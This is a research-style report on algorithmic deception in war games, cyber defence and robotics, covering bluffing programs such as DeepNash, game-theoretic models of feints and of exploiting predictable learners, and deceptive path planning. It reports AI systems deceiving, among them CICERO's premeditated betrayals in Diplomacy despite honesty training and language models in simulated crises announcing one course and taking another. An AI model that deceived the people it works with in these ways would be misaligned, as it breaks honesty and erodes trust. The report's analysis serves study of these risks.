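# Algorithmic deception in military and cyber conflict: autonomous systems that rewrite their own tactics

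## What deception in conflict is, and what it means for a machine to rewrite its tactics

Algorithmic deception in conflict is the use of computer systems to mislead an opponent in war, in cyber operations or in games that model them. The systems range from dummy vehicles and fake servers to programs that learn through practice when bluffing works. Some also change their own decision rules as the opponent responds, which raises further questions about testing, blame and the law of war. RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that misdirection technologies were winning out over the complete view of the battlefield that American planners had hoped AI would give them.

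Stratego, a war-like board game, offers a clear example. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces and can see where the enemy's pieces stand, but not their ranks. A clash reveals both pieces and removes the weaker one. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy can capture it by attacking first. In an online match against a human, DeepNash, a program from the AI company DeepMind, chased the human's 8 with an unidentified piece, as a player holding the 10 might do. The human lured the piece towards their Spy, then used the Spy to attack. The pursuing piece was a Scout, ranked 2, and the human lost the Spy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bluff, and say they use such words because a human observer would naturally read the play that way. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches against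 people.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Deceiving an opponent means making it believe something false, or miss something true, in a way that benefits the deceiver. The British army did both in Operation Bertram, before the Second Battle of El Alamein in October 1942. Crews fitted tanks with 722 light canvas covers that made them look like trucks from the air. Engineers also laid a dummy water pipeline towards the south at about five miles a day and left several days' work unfinished when the attack began, so that German observers would expect a later attack in the wrong place. The National Archives' *Western Desert deception, dummy Tomahawk aircraft* (1942) includes photographs of the pipeline and the concealed supply dumps. Wilhelm von Thoma, a captured German general, later told the British that he had expected the attack in the south and had overestimated their strength by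 at least one armoured division.

DeepNash hides information about its pieces as well as bluffing. In one match it could have taken an enemy 6 with its 9, but it gave that move no weight, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent but had revealed almost nothing, and it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%.

Military planners use false beliefs to change what an enemy does. Under the U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), they start with what the enemy must do or refrain from doing, such as keeping an armoured reserve in place until 36 hours into the operation. They then identify the commander with the authority to give that order and work out what this commander would have to believe. The deception fails if the enemy accepts the story but doesn't change its behaviour. According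 to a summary of the manual by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), planners can increase the enemy's uncertainty to delay a decision, or reduce it, which can lead a commander to act confidently on a mistake.

### Whether deception needs intent

The Army manual defines military deception as action taken to "deliberately mislead". This matches the common view, described in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, that people can mislead by accident but deceive only on purpose. A staff officer clearly has purposes, but it is much less clear that a trained program does.

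Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* in February 2020 that machine deception is not necessarily a person deceiving with a tool. Programs that train alongside other programs, Roff wrote, can learn to hide resources or send false information without understanding what deception is. The opposing view rests on intent, which in Roff's account requires a theory of mind, meaning an ability to reason about what others want, believe and are likely to do. The AI of the time lacked that ability.

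Roff divided such behaviour into acts of commission and acts of omission. A program that defends a network deceives by commission when it feeds an intruder false information. A tax assistant that leaves income off a return deceives by omission, and so might a robot swarm that learns to conceal itself on a battlefield. The two categories correspond to showing the false and hiding the real.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, kept intent in the definition of deception but defined intent so that an observer can look for it in behaviour. They illustrate this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender holds its position or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The defender scores 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for holding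 if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone.

Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender then scores 1 by retreating and 2 by holding, so it holds, as a strong one would. The attacker learns nothing from seeing a defender hold, and since nine in ten defenders are strong, its best choice is not to attack.

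To count as a deceiver, the weak defender must intend to bring about the attacker's decision, and the attacker must believe something false that the defender does not. Ward and colleagues infer belief from behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. The attacker stays away as though every defender were strong, but would attack a defender it knew to be weak, so it has a false belief. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently had the effect already been guaranteed. The weak defender would have retreated if no attack had been coming, so it intends to keep the attacker away and therefore counts as a deceiver.

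Under this definition, it is not deception when a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield but a noisy channel causes the message to mislead another submarine. Nor is it deception when a tennis umpire makes a wrong call in good faith. The definition's weakness, which Ward and colleagues concede, is that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine what it believes or intends. A later paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), nevertheless used a behavioural definition to infer the intentions of learning agents and of language models, which are programs that generate text.

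The functional view defines deception by its effects rather than by intent. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, take it from the study of animal signals, where mimicry can count as deception whatever the animal has in mind. They define a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief inconsistent with the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and this benefits the sender or may do so. To exclude errors that benefit the sender by chance, they ask whether the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether changing it in a controlled test changes what the receiver does. Park and co-authors had earlier taken a similar view, writing of "the systematic production of false beliefs in others" (quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

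The two approaches agree on most cases. Under both, the weak defender deceives, but the submarine and the umpire do not, because they gain nothing from the other side's mistake. The approaches differ on a program that makes a misleading move because training made it common, and would make it even if the opponent's reaction no longer mattered. Such a program lacks intent in Ward's sense, but the opponent still loses the Spy. To find out whether DeepNash's move with the Scout was such a case, a researcher would have to change what the opponent could see or do and check whether the move changed too.

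From here on, this report uses "deception" in the functional sense, defined by effects rather than intent, unless it states otherwise. Effects are easier to measure than intentions, and the losing side suffers them whatever the intent. Intent still matters in the law of war, which allows ruses such as decoys but forbids perfidy, the abuse of legal protections to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

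### Policies, learning and opponent models

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. DeepNash's policy is a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the visible board, the ranks each hidden piece could still have and the last forty moves, and returns a probability for every possible move. DeepNash then picks its move at random according to those probabilities, which makes its play a mixed strategy. It may choose a different move the next time it faces the same position, and an opponent could easily mistake that for adaptation even though the policy has not changed.

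Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The designers choose the reward but don't specify the tactics. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost at Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

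The learning rule underlying DeepNash shows how a bluff can arise from such a reward. In its basic form, the probability p(a) of an action a changes at the rate

p(a) × [Q(a) − average Q],

where Q(a) is the payoff to expect from the action and the average runs over everything the policy might do. Actions that do better than average become more common. If chasing with a Scout draws out enemy Spies and so wins games, the policy will chase with Scouts more often, and nobody has to program the idea of a bluff.

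In self-play, the policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepNash learned this way, with no human games to imitate. So did Ataraxos, a later and stronger Stratego program, over 163 million games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, matched it against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to his play, and spread twenty games over three weeks so that he could search for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, which shows that a program can beat a top player at a game of concealment without adjusting to him.

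An opponent model is a system's estimate of how its opponent decides. DeepNash has no explicit opponent model, but Ataraxos has something close, a second network that predicts the ranks of the enemy's hidden pieces by assuming the enemy plays much as Ataraxos does. In a simulated bargaining game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, the sender of offers has a fuller model. The receiver tries to infer from the offers whether the sender is self-interested or acting randomly, and it stops rejecting offers strategically once it concludes that the sender is acting randomly. A sender that can simulate this reasoning makes random-looking offers, and the receiver accepts them. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes this deception, which targets the opponent's inference, from deception learned by trial and error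 alone, and notes that systems that learn this second way are sometimes easy to trick.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it write answers, plans and computer code. New instructions or a record of recent events can change what it does without changing its weights. It can also write a new version of a program, including the program that runs it.

### Three questions about an "adaptive" system

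Engineers and journalists call very different machines "adaptive." These machines can differ in what changes, when it changes, and whether a person approves the change.

An autonomous system can adapt by updating its estimate of the opponent, which feeds into a fixed policy, or by changing its learned weights or code, which changes the policy itself. In this report, only the second counts as rewriting tactics.

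The change can come before, between or during engagements. Ataraxos is a borderline case. Before each move, it simulates the candidate moves and applies one more learning step, but only to the current decision. Its stored weights do not change, so by the definition above it makes a new choice under the same policy and does not rewrite its tactics.

Approval can be nominal when an official authorises a machine once to produce new versions, rather than having an engineer inspect and approve each version before it goes into service. The official has then approved a process, possibly without knowing what it will produce.

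Three invented systems show how the answers differ. The first is a dummy vehicle that picks a new direction at random every few minutes. The second is a jammer that listens to an enemy radar, continually estimates which frequency the radar will use next, and follows a fixed rule to transmit on that frequency. The third is a program that guards a computer network. After each attack, it uses a language model to write several new versions of its own code, tests them against a recording of the attack, and installs the best one.

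| System | What changes | When | Does a person approve the change? | Does it deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random decoy | Nothing | Never | There is no change to approve | Yes |
| Jammer | Its estimate of the radar | During the engagement | No; engineers approved only the fixed rule | Yes, if it sends false echoes |
| Self-replacing program | Its code | Between attacks | Only if someone reviews each version | Only if the new code misleads intruders |

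The decoy deceives without adapting. The jammer adapts, though it doesn't rewrite its tactics, and it deceives the radar crew when it sends a false echo that gives them a false belief. If it sends noise instead, the crew may know that their radar is being jammed. The guard program does rewrite its tactics, but it deceives nobody if the new code only blocks intruders faster.

### Where the deception comes from

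Systems also differ in how they come to deceive. Designers build deception into a decoy. DeepNash learned to bluff because its designers rewarded good play in a game where good play includes bluffing. A system may start to deceive even though nothing in its design, reward or instructions called for it.

The last of these is hard to establish, as the case of CICERO shows. Meta built this program to play Diplomacy, a game of alliances and negotiation. It tried to make CICERO honest and described it as "largely honest and helpful". The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* found premeditated deception in Meta's own game records, including one episode in which CICERO was playing France. Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, so planning to win can lead a program to deceive even if its makers never ask it to.

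Chen and colleagues count imitation of training data among the sources of AI deception, along with badly specified rewards. A language model trained on many human accounts of bluffs and feints may reproduce one without any instruction to mislead. An experimenter who reports unprompted deception therefore has to publish the full instructions and the scoring rule, and even then cannot easily rule out that the model was repeating something from its training text.

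## Why deception pays, and why a predictable learner can be led

Suppose an attacker chooses one of two targets in each round of a conflict. Target 1 is worth 3 points and target 2 is worth 1. A defender can guard only one, and an attack on the guarded target scores nothing. Both sides choose at the same time. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, which makes the game zero-sum.

A fixed habit would hurt either side. If the defender always guarded target 1, the attacker would collect 1 point every round from target 2. If the defender always guarded target 2, the attacker would collect 3 from target 1. So the defender has to choose at random, guarding target 1 with some probability q. The attacker then earns an average of 3(1 − q) by hitting target 1 and q by hitting target 2. Since the attacker will choose the target with the higher average, the defender minimizes its losses by making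 the two averages equal, which gives q = 3/4.

The attacker's mix follows in the same way. If it hits target 1 with probability p, the defender loses 1 − p on average by guarding target 1 and 3p by guarding target 2. These losses are equal at p = 1/4. The attacker goes for the valuable target only a quarter of the time because the defender is usually there. This pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, since neither side gains by changing only its own. The attacker averages 0.75 points a round.

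### A defender that learns from the record

The defender can learn from experience by counting past attacks and guarding whichever target would have prevented more loss. If s is the share of attacks that fell on target 1, always guarding target 1 would have prevented an average loss of 3s a round, and always guarding target 2 would have prevented 1 − s. The defender guards target 1 whenever s is at least a quarter, and also before the first attack, when it has no record. Game theorists call this rule "follow the leader", and it works well if attacks are random draws from a fixed distribution.

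An attacker who knows the rule can work out in advance which target will be guarded each time. The attacker hits target 1 when the share is below a quarter and target 2 otherwise.

| Round | Share of past attacks on target 1 | Defender guards | Attacker hits | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
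| 5 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 2/7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

From round 2 onwards, the attacker earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 points every four rounds. This averages 1.5 points per round, twice the equilibrium value, and no other sequence of attacks does better in the long run.

An analyst who checked only how often each target is attacked and guarded would miss this. Over many rounds the attacker hits target 1 a quarter of the time and the defender guards it three quarters of the time, exactly as in equilibrium. The attacker gains from its timing, because it never hits a guarded target.

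This defender adapts after every attack, but its policy stays the same. Rewriting the policy would not help by itself. If the defender retrained a neural network after each attack by a deterministic procedure, an attacker who knew the procedure and the record of past attacks could run it too and predict which target the defender would guard next. The same is true of any known deterministic rule for adapting. The attacker's schedule is also predictable, and a defender who worked it out could guard the right target every time and leave the attacker with nothing. Programs that rewrite their strategies between games can cycle in this way, with each new strategy beating the last.

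### What a counting opponent gives away

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, July 2026) studies opponents of this kind in general. Its "count-based" learner chooses its next move based only on how often the other player has made each move before. It acts as though past play predicts future play, and the deceiver exploits this by changing how it plays. The paper compares the deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

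The "deception bonus" is how much more the best sequence of moves earns than the best mixed strategy a player could announce and keep to, known as the Stackelberg strategy. Because the announced strategy can be mixed, randomising does not count as deception in this model. In the two-target game, the announced strategy earns 0.75 a round and the best sequence earns 1.5, so the bonus is 0.75 a round.

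The bonus varies widely between games. There is none if one of the learner's moves is best for it whatever the deceiver does, because no false belief will change its choice. In other games the bonus can be arbitrarily large. Sometimes the deceiver has to give up points first. In one game that Ahmadi and colleagues constructed, a player who always makes the best immediate move earns 1 point a round. With one payoff set at 10, the same player could earn 10 points every second round by making a move in between that earns nothing but tempts the learner into a mistake. The preparation can also be very long. In another game, the deceiver has only five moves to choose from but needs 12,901 rounds to lead the learner into its one harmful mistake and gain from it.

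They also computed the bonus in random games, with 500 trials for each setting. It was much larger on average in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In zero-sum games it also grew with the number of available moves.

Their main theorem shows that finding the best deception against a follow-the-leader opponent is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method can solve every case, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Under the same assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff, or come within T^α of it over T rounds, for any constant α between 0 and 1. The theorem holds even in zero-sum games.

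The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a game. Each of the deceiver's moves sets one variable to true or false, and the learner makes its ruinous mistake only if the moves so far satisfy every clause of the puzzle, so anyone who could reliably find a good deception could solve the puzzle. The proof assumes that the deceiver knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's rule, and that the learner remembers everything and breaks ties in a fixed order. It also needs one enormous payoff and a list of moves that grows with the puzzle. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays hard in zero-sum games with modest whole-number payoffs.

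This should give a defender little comfort, because the theorem is about the worst case and small games are easy to solve. Since the learner looks only at counts, the deceiver can fill in a table with the best total payoff for each combination of counts. For the two-target game over 1,000 rounds, the table has about half a million entries, which a laptop can handle. The deceiver also doesn't need to know the learner's exact rule. Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that works against a learner that has a limited memory and uses one of a known list of rules. It secures at least half the best possible payoff, less an amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the game goes on. The method requires a neutral move that earns both sides nothing and so clears the learner's memory.

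Defenders that try to learn what an attacker wants can be tricked in a related way. In the security games of *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), the defender commits to a pattern of guarding after watching how an attacker responds to earlier ones. The attacker can imitate a different kind of attacker, so the defender learns the wrong preferences. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for several versions of the learning process, the deceiver can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly so. The defender can recover some of the loss by planning for the imitation, which significantly improved its results in the 2019 paper's randomly generated games.

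### Learning at random

The usual remedy is to learn gradually and choose at random. An algorithm called Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, keeps a score S for each option, which here is the total that guarding that target would have saved so far. It then picks each option with probability proportional to exp(ηS), where η is a small number called the step size. With a step size tuned for 1,000 rounds, a first attack on target 1 raises the probability of guarding it from 50% to about 52%, whereas follow the leader would move the whole guard to target 1.

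A learner's regret is the difference between what it lost and what the best single option would have lost over the same rounds. Hedge is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average regret falls towards zero whatever the attacker does. In the two-target game, the standard bound on its average regret after T rounds is

3 × √(ln 2 / (2T)),

where 3 is the largest possible loss in a round. The best single guard loses either 3s or 1 − s a round, and the smaller of these never exceeds 0.75. Hedge's average loss therefore exceeds 0.75 by at most this amount, which is about 0.056 after 1,000 rounds. An attacker who knows the algorithm can earn at most about 0.81 a round, compared with 1.5 against follow the leader.

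The guarantee holds on average over the defender's random draws, and only if the attacker can't see a draw before choosing where to attack. The defender must find out after each round where the attack fell, so that it can score both options, and it must know the largest possible loss. To get this exact bound, it must also know the number of rounds in advance. It must also be free to choose either guard in every round. A defender with a limited stock of interceptor missiles doesn't have that freedom, because it has to decide whether to fire one now or save it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against an adversary who chooses the sequence of moves.

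Even when the conditions hold, the attacker can gain a small surplus. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, found two ways to do this against a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. The attacker can play the equilibrium mix and gain while the learner is still discovering which of its options are bad. This gains nothing in the two-target game, where both guards do equally well against that mix. The attacker can also alternate between strategies around the equilibrium mix, so that the learner is always adjusting to the previous one. The second method works better when the learner's step size is large, and the first when it is small. The learner best limits the surplus with a step size proportional to 1/√T. The attacker's total surplus over T rounds then grows only as √T, so the surplus per round shrinks towards zero.

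Poor information does not protect the learner much either. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis gave the learner inaccurate scores, like those a goalkeeper might get from unreliable reports about a penalty taker. An attacker who knew the algorithm could still gain a surplus of order √T under fairly general conditions on the errors.

A no-regret learner has much less protection when the game is not zero-sum, as in a crisis where both sides would lose from a war. It still does nearly as well as its best single option, but this no longer limits what the opponent earns. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, an opponent can secure roughly its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, and in some games it can earn strictly more against Hedge.

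A stricter standard, no swap regret, removes that extra gain. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) defines swap regret by comparing the learner's results with those it would have had under every consistent substitution, such as guarding target 2 each time it had guarded target 1. Against a learner with no swap regret, the opponent can do no better than play its Stackelberg strategy, according to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026).

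### When a bluff stays believable

The attacker in these examples deceives through the pattern of its attacks over many rounds. A bluff can also work in a single encounter, as in a signalling game. One player, the sender, knows something the other doesn't and acts first. The receiver sees the action, revises its belief and responds. In the war game that Ward and colleagues used to define deception, the defender was the sender. Nine in ten defenders were strong, so every weak one could safely hold its position.

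Suppose instead that only 30 defenders in 100 are strong. If all 70 weak ones held, most holders would be weak, and the attacker would attack every holder. In equilibrium, only 30 weak defenders hold, alongside the 30 strong ones. Half of the holders are then weak, so the attacker does equally well by attacking or staying away. It attacks half of the holders at random and everyone who retreats. A weak defender expects one point either way, because retreating scores 1 for certain and holding has an even chance of scoring 2 or 0.

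So a bluff stays believable only while enough of those who send the same signal are telling the truth. With these payoffs, bluffers cannot outnumber the strong defenders they imitate.

The same reasoning applies when the signal is movement. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) solves a game in which an attacker heads for one of two goals while a defender guesses which. The attacker mixes direct and indirect routes in proportions that leave the defender's best guess correct on average but often wrong.

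Players can also gain by being vague. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled a state that signals its ability to retaliate for cyberattacks but cannot always tell who attacked. The state can raise its expected payoff by sending noisy signals. In some equilibria these signals deter the attacker, while in another the state gains because they provoke more attacks.

A player may also want the enemy to believe opposite things at different times. A strong state in a crisis has to prove that it isn't bluffing, but once war begins, it gains from surprise if the enemy thinks it weak. Slantchev (2010) argued in *Feigning Weakness* that these incentives conflict.

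A weak defender that holds gives up the point it could have had by retreating. A message that requires no sacrifice is harder to believe. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) gives the argument for two players with opposed interests. If the message carried any information, the receiver would use it to do better, and the sender would do worse. The sender would therefore make the message uninformative, and in equilibrium the receiver ignores it. Yet people are often deceived by such messages from their enemies, and language models in simulated crises announce one course and take another. Either the signals in real conflicts require some sacrifice, or some of the players are not fully rational.

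### Feints

Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, explored the first possibility. Their example is Operation Fortitude, which concealed the Allies' plan to land in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton and gave it inflatable tanks, plywood aircraft and heavy radio traffic to suggest a landing at the Pas de Calais. Nineteen German divisions were still there after the Normandy landings began.

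In the model, an attacker divides its forces between two places, one of which matters more to it. The defender cannot see the division, but it receives a signal that is more likely to indicate the place with more troops. The defender then divides its own forces.

The best feint depends on how good the defender's signal is. If the signal is poor, the attacker always sends most of its force to the real objective and a small part to the other place, which is enough to confuse the defender. If the signal is good, a small feint does not fool the defender. A large feint also fails if the attacker always makes one, because the defender will assume the opposite of what it sees. The attacker therefore has to vary its plan, sometimes sending everything to the real objective and sometimes sending more than half of its force to the other place.

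Better surveillance can therefore help the attacker. In the model, an attacker who cares about only one of the places gains 0.5 when the signal is almost useless. The gain drops to zero when the chance that the signal indicates a place equals the share of forces there. As the signal improves beyond that point, the gain rises back towards 0.25, because the attacker needs fewer troops to produce a false signal. This result assumes that the sensor shows only where the larger force seems to be. If the sensor could tell the real attack from the diversion, the attacker would gain nothing from the feint. Defenders who place decoys on a computer network, including those who use learning programs to do it, also have to decide how much of their resources to use for deception.

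Crawford objected that inflatable tanks were so cheap that Fortitude was closer to a free message than to a large diversion of force. That is only partly fair, since the Allies also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The stronger objection is that Hendricks and McAfee treat the two places alike, although Calais was the easier target, and their model cannot explain why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and land at Calais.

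*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) assumes that some players follow simple habits. It uses the two-target game, with Calais as target 1 and Normandy as target 2, and the attacker first sends a free message about where it will strike. Attackers with simple habits always go to Calais, but some announce this truthfully and others lie. Defenders with simple habits either believe the message or assume the opposite. The remaining players on both sides, called sophisticated, know how common each habit is and respond as well as they can.

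A sophisticated attacker can announce Normandy and strike Calais, the more valuable target, but this works only against defenders who believe the announcement. Sophisticated defenders stay at Calais because attackers with simple habits all strike there. The attacker can instead announce Calais and strike Normandy, as the Allies did. A success there gains less, but the plan also beats sophisticated defenders, who accept losing Normandy in order to cover Calais.

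In lecture slides from October 2001, Crawford worked through an illustrative case in which Calais is worth 1.4 times as much as Normandy, believers are three times as common as doubters, and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers. The Allied choice is then the only equilibrium if fewer than 58% of defenders are believers and fewer than 26% of attackers are sophisticated. With more believers, the attacker should feint at Normandy instead. Crawford called these ranges plausible, but nobody measured the proportions in 1944.

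When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, free lies give the liar no advantage, and average payoffs return to their equilibrium values. Such lies help only while some opponents respond by habit, like the defender that counts past attacks.

### When the players see different games

All of these models assume that both sides know which moves are possible. A hypergame drops that assumption by modeling separately the game each player believes it is in. These games may differ in the players, the available moves or the outcomes each side prefers.

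Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that Scissors exists. Paper looks safe to that player because it beats Rock and ties with itself. An opponent who knows the full game plays Scissors and wins. In hypergame theory, such an outcome is called strategic surprise. A classic 1979 analysis applied the theory to the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders had largely discounted a major German attack through the Ardennes.

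The two-target game shows how much a defender can lose through such a gap. If there is a third target, worth 2, that only the attacker knows about, the defender still guards target 1 three quarters of the time and target 2 the rest, and the attacker takes 2 points a round from the third. If the defender knew about all three targets, it would guard target 1 with probability 0.6 and the third target with probability 0.4, and the attacker would average only 1.2 points a round.

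Hedge gives no protection here. Its guarantee is relative to the best single option on the defender's list, which contains only targets 1 and 2. Guarding either one loses 2 points every round, so the defender has no regret even though it loses more than it would to the attacker who exploited follow the leader. To fix this, the defender must notice that an attack has fallen somewhere unexpected and add a new option. An attacker who expects this may save the third target for the moment when a single success matters most.

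Hypergame theory sorts these situations into levels. At the first level, nobody realises that the players see different games. At the second, at least one player realises this and can plan around the other's mistake or try to preserve it. At the third, a player also reasons about what one opponent believes about another's view of the game.

Military planners can use a simpler form, which Trencsenyi and colleagues trace to work from 2000. The planner lists several guesses about how the enemy will choose, including the equilibrium mix, and weights each by how likely it seems. Acting on this opponent model carries a risk. If the attacker in the original two-target game gives any weight to the idea that the defender always guards target 1, its best reply is to hit target 2 every time. A defender who has encouraged that idea can wait at target 2. In their review of 49 studies, Trencsenyi and colleagues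 found that practical systems usually simplify the theory and seldom use this weighted form.

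## How machines learn to deceive: misleading movement and network decoys

Even when deception would help, a machine still has to work out which misleading action to take. Some programs calculate the action from a model of the opponent, and others learn it by trial and error. Researchers have studied both methods in two settings. In one, a vehicle hides its destination from an observer. In the other, the defender of a computer network places decoys to mislead an intruder.

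### Hiding a destination

An observer can guess where a vehicle is going by assuming that it travels efficiently. Any detour on the way to a goal then counts as evidence against that goal. In a rule that Rostobaya and colleagues take from work on deceptive robot motion by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), the observer's belief in a goal is proportional to

prior probability of the goal × exp(−detour).

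The detour is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest distance still to go, minus the shortest distance from the start.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely and each is ten steps from the start. After four steps, the vehicle is six steps from A and eight from B. It has made no detour if it is going to A, but a detour of 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 steps if it is going to B. The two weights are 1 and exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the observer assigns A a probability of 1/1.135, or 88%. A vehicle bound for B has created this false belief by adding two steps to its route.

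Dragan and colleagues' method can plan two kinds of misleading path. An exaggerated path heads towards the false goal, while an ambiguous path makes both goals look about equally likely for as long as possible. Both plans are one-sided because the method is given the observer's rule for guessing the goal and treats that rule as fixed.

Rostobaya and colleagues solved a game in which the observer, a defender, expects deception. For each unit of distance the attacker travels, the defender permanently commits one unit of resources to one of two goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal when it arrives. If the defender knew the real goal, the amount there would equal the attacker's shortest distance to it.

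The main example uses a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles. The defender initially believes there is a 60% chance that the attacker is heading for goal 1, which is 15 steps away. In equilibrium, all attackers set out along the same route, which has two forks. Attackers heading for goal 2 follow it to the end, while those heading for goal 1 turn off at the first fork with probability 1/3 and at the second with probability 2/3.

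When the defender sees an attacker pass the first fork, the defender updates its belief using Bayes' rule. The probability that an attacker is bound for goal 1 and passes the fork is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the probability that it is bound for goal 2 and passes the fork is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Because these probabilities are equal, the defender's belief in goal 1 falls from 60% to 50%, and it has no reason to prefer either goal until the attacker reveals its destination at the second fork.

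On such a grid, the defender's best rule is to reinforce goal 1 whenever the attacker gets closer to it than ever before, and goal 2 otherwise. Any path to goal 1, however long, contains exactly 15 such steps, so an attacker bound for goal 1 always finds 15 units there. That attacker gains nothing from taking a longer path, but its presence on the shared route helps hide attackers bound for goal 2, who find only 6 units on average. The overall average is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 6 = 11.4.

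An attacker who knows this rule still cannot push the average below 11.4. The defender that counted past attacks lost heavily because it was predictable, but this defender sees each step before responding.

Rostobaya and colleagues also tested a defender that reinforces whichever goal looks more likely, assuming the attacker travels efficiently. Against the same equilibrium attacker, this defender placed an average of 11 units at the real goal. The difference of 0.4 is small, but the attacker had not adjusted its path to exploit this defender and might have done better if it had.

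They then generated 200 random maps at each of several obstacle densities and compared how the attacker's options performed against the equilibrium defender. Ambiguous paths did better than exaggerated ones, but both did worse than the equilibrium paths. Adding obstacles reduced the average value of hiding the destination but made it vary more from map to map. Obstacles that keep the routes to both goals together help the attacker, while those that separate the routes early give it little chance to deceive. From some starting points, the attacker's best plan was to go straight to its goal.

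The longer paths in this game result from a calculation meant only to reduce the resources at the real goal. Nobody labelled any move as deceptive. The defender revises its belief during play, but both sides' strategies stay fixed.

### Observers that learn or look away

An observer that watches many journeys can correct its assumptions. Suppose it finds that half of the earlier vehicles that started towards A went on to B. After the same first four steps, it now puts the probability of A at 50% instead of 88%. A vehicle that keeps exaggerating travels further without misleading the observer, so the deceiver has to change as well. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to study this repeated contest.

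Observers can also miss things because their attention is limited. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) models this with a defender that chooses what to perceive throughout a game. An intruder can gain from a fact the defender fails to notice, without sending any false signal. On an 11-by-11 grid, the defender can move only along the top row, while the intruder can move in any direction and tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so neither player can be sure where the other will be. The experiments test several rules for choosing what to perceive against several rules for choosing the intruder's moves, both on this grid and in randomly generated games.

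Robots had deceived each other in laboratories long before this work. In *Acting deceptively* (2011), Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin described a robot that could mislead a pursuer. According to Georgia Tech, where they worked, the robot first checked that it was in conflict with the pursuer and would benefit from deceiving it. It then chose a false signal to suit that pursuer. The hiding robot fooled its pursuer in three quarters of 20 hide-and-seek games, according to Discover's *A Hide-and-Seek-Playing Robot Learns How to Lie*.

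Unlike Wagner and Arkin, Dario Floreano and colleagues did not program their robots to deceive. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes how they evolved small colonies of robots that searched for food among poison sources that looked the same as the food. Deceptive signalling emerged in some of the colonies. Floreano and Keller (2010) review experiments of this type in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. A simple neural network controls each robot, and the networks undergo random mutation and selection over a few hundred generations. *After 150 years of watching* concludes that behaviour can be deceptive in its effects even in very simple systems.

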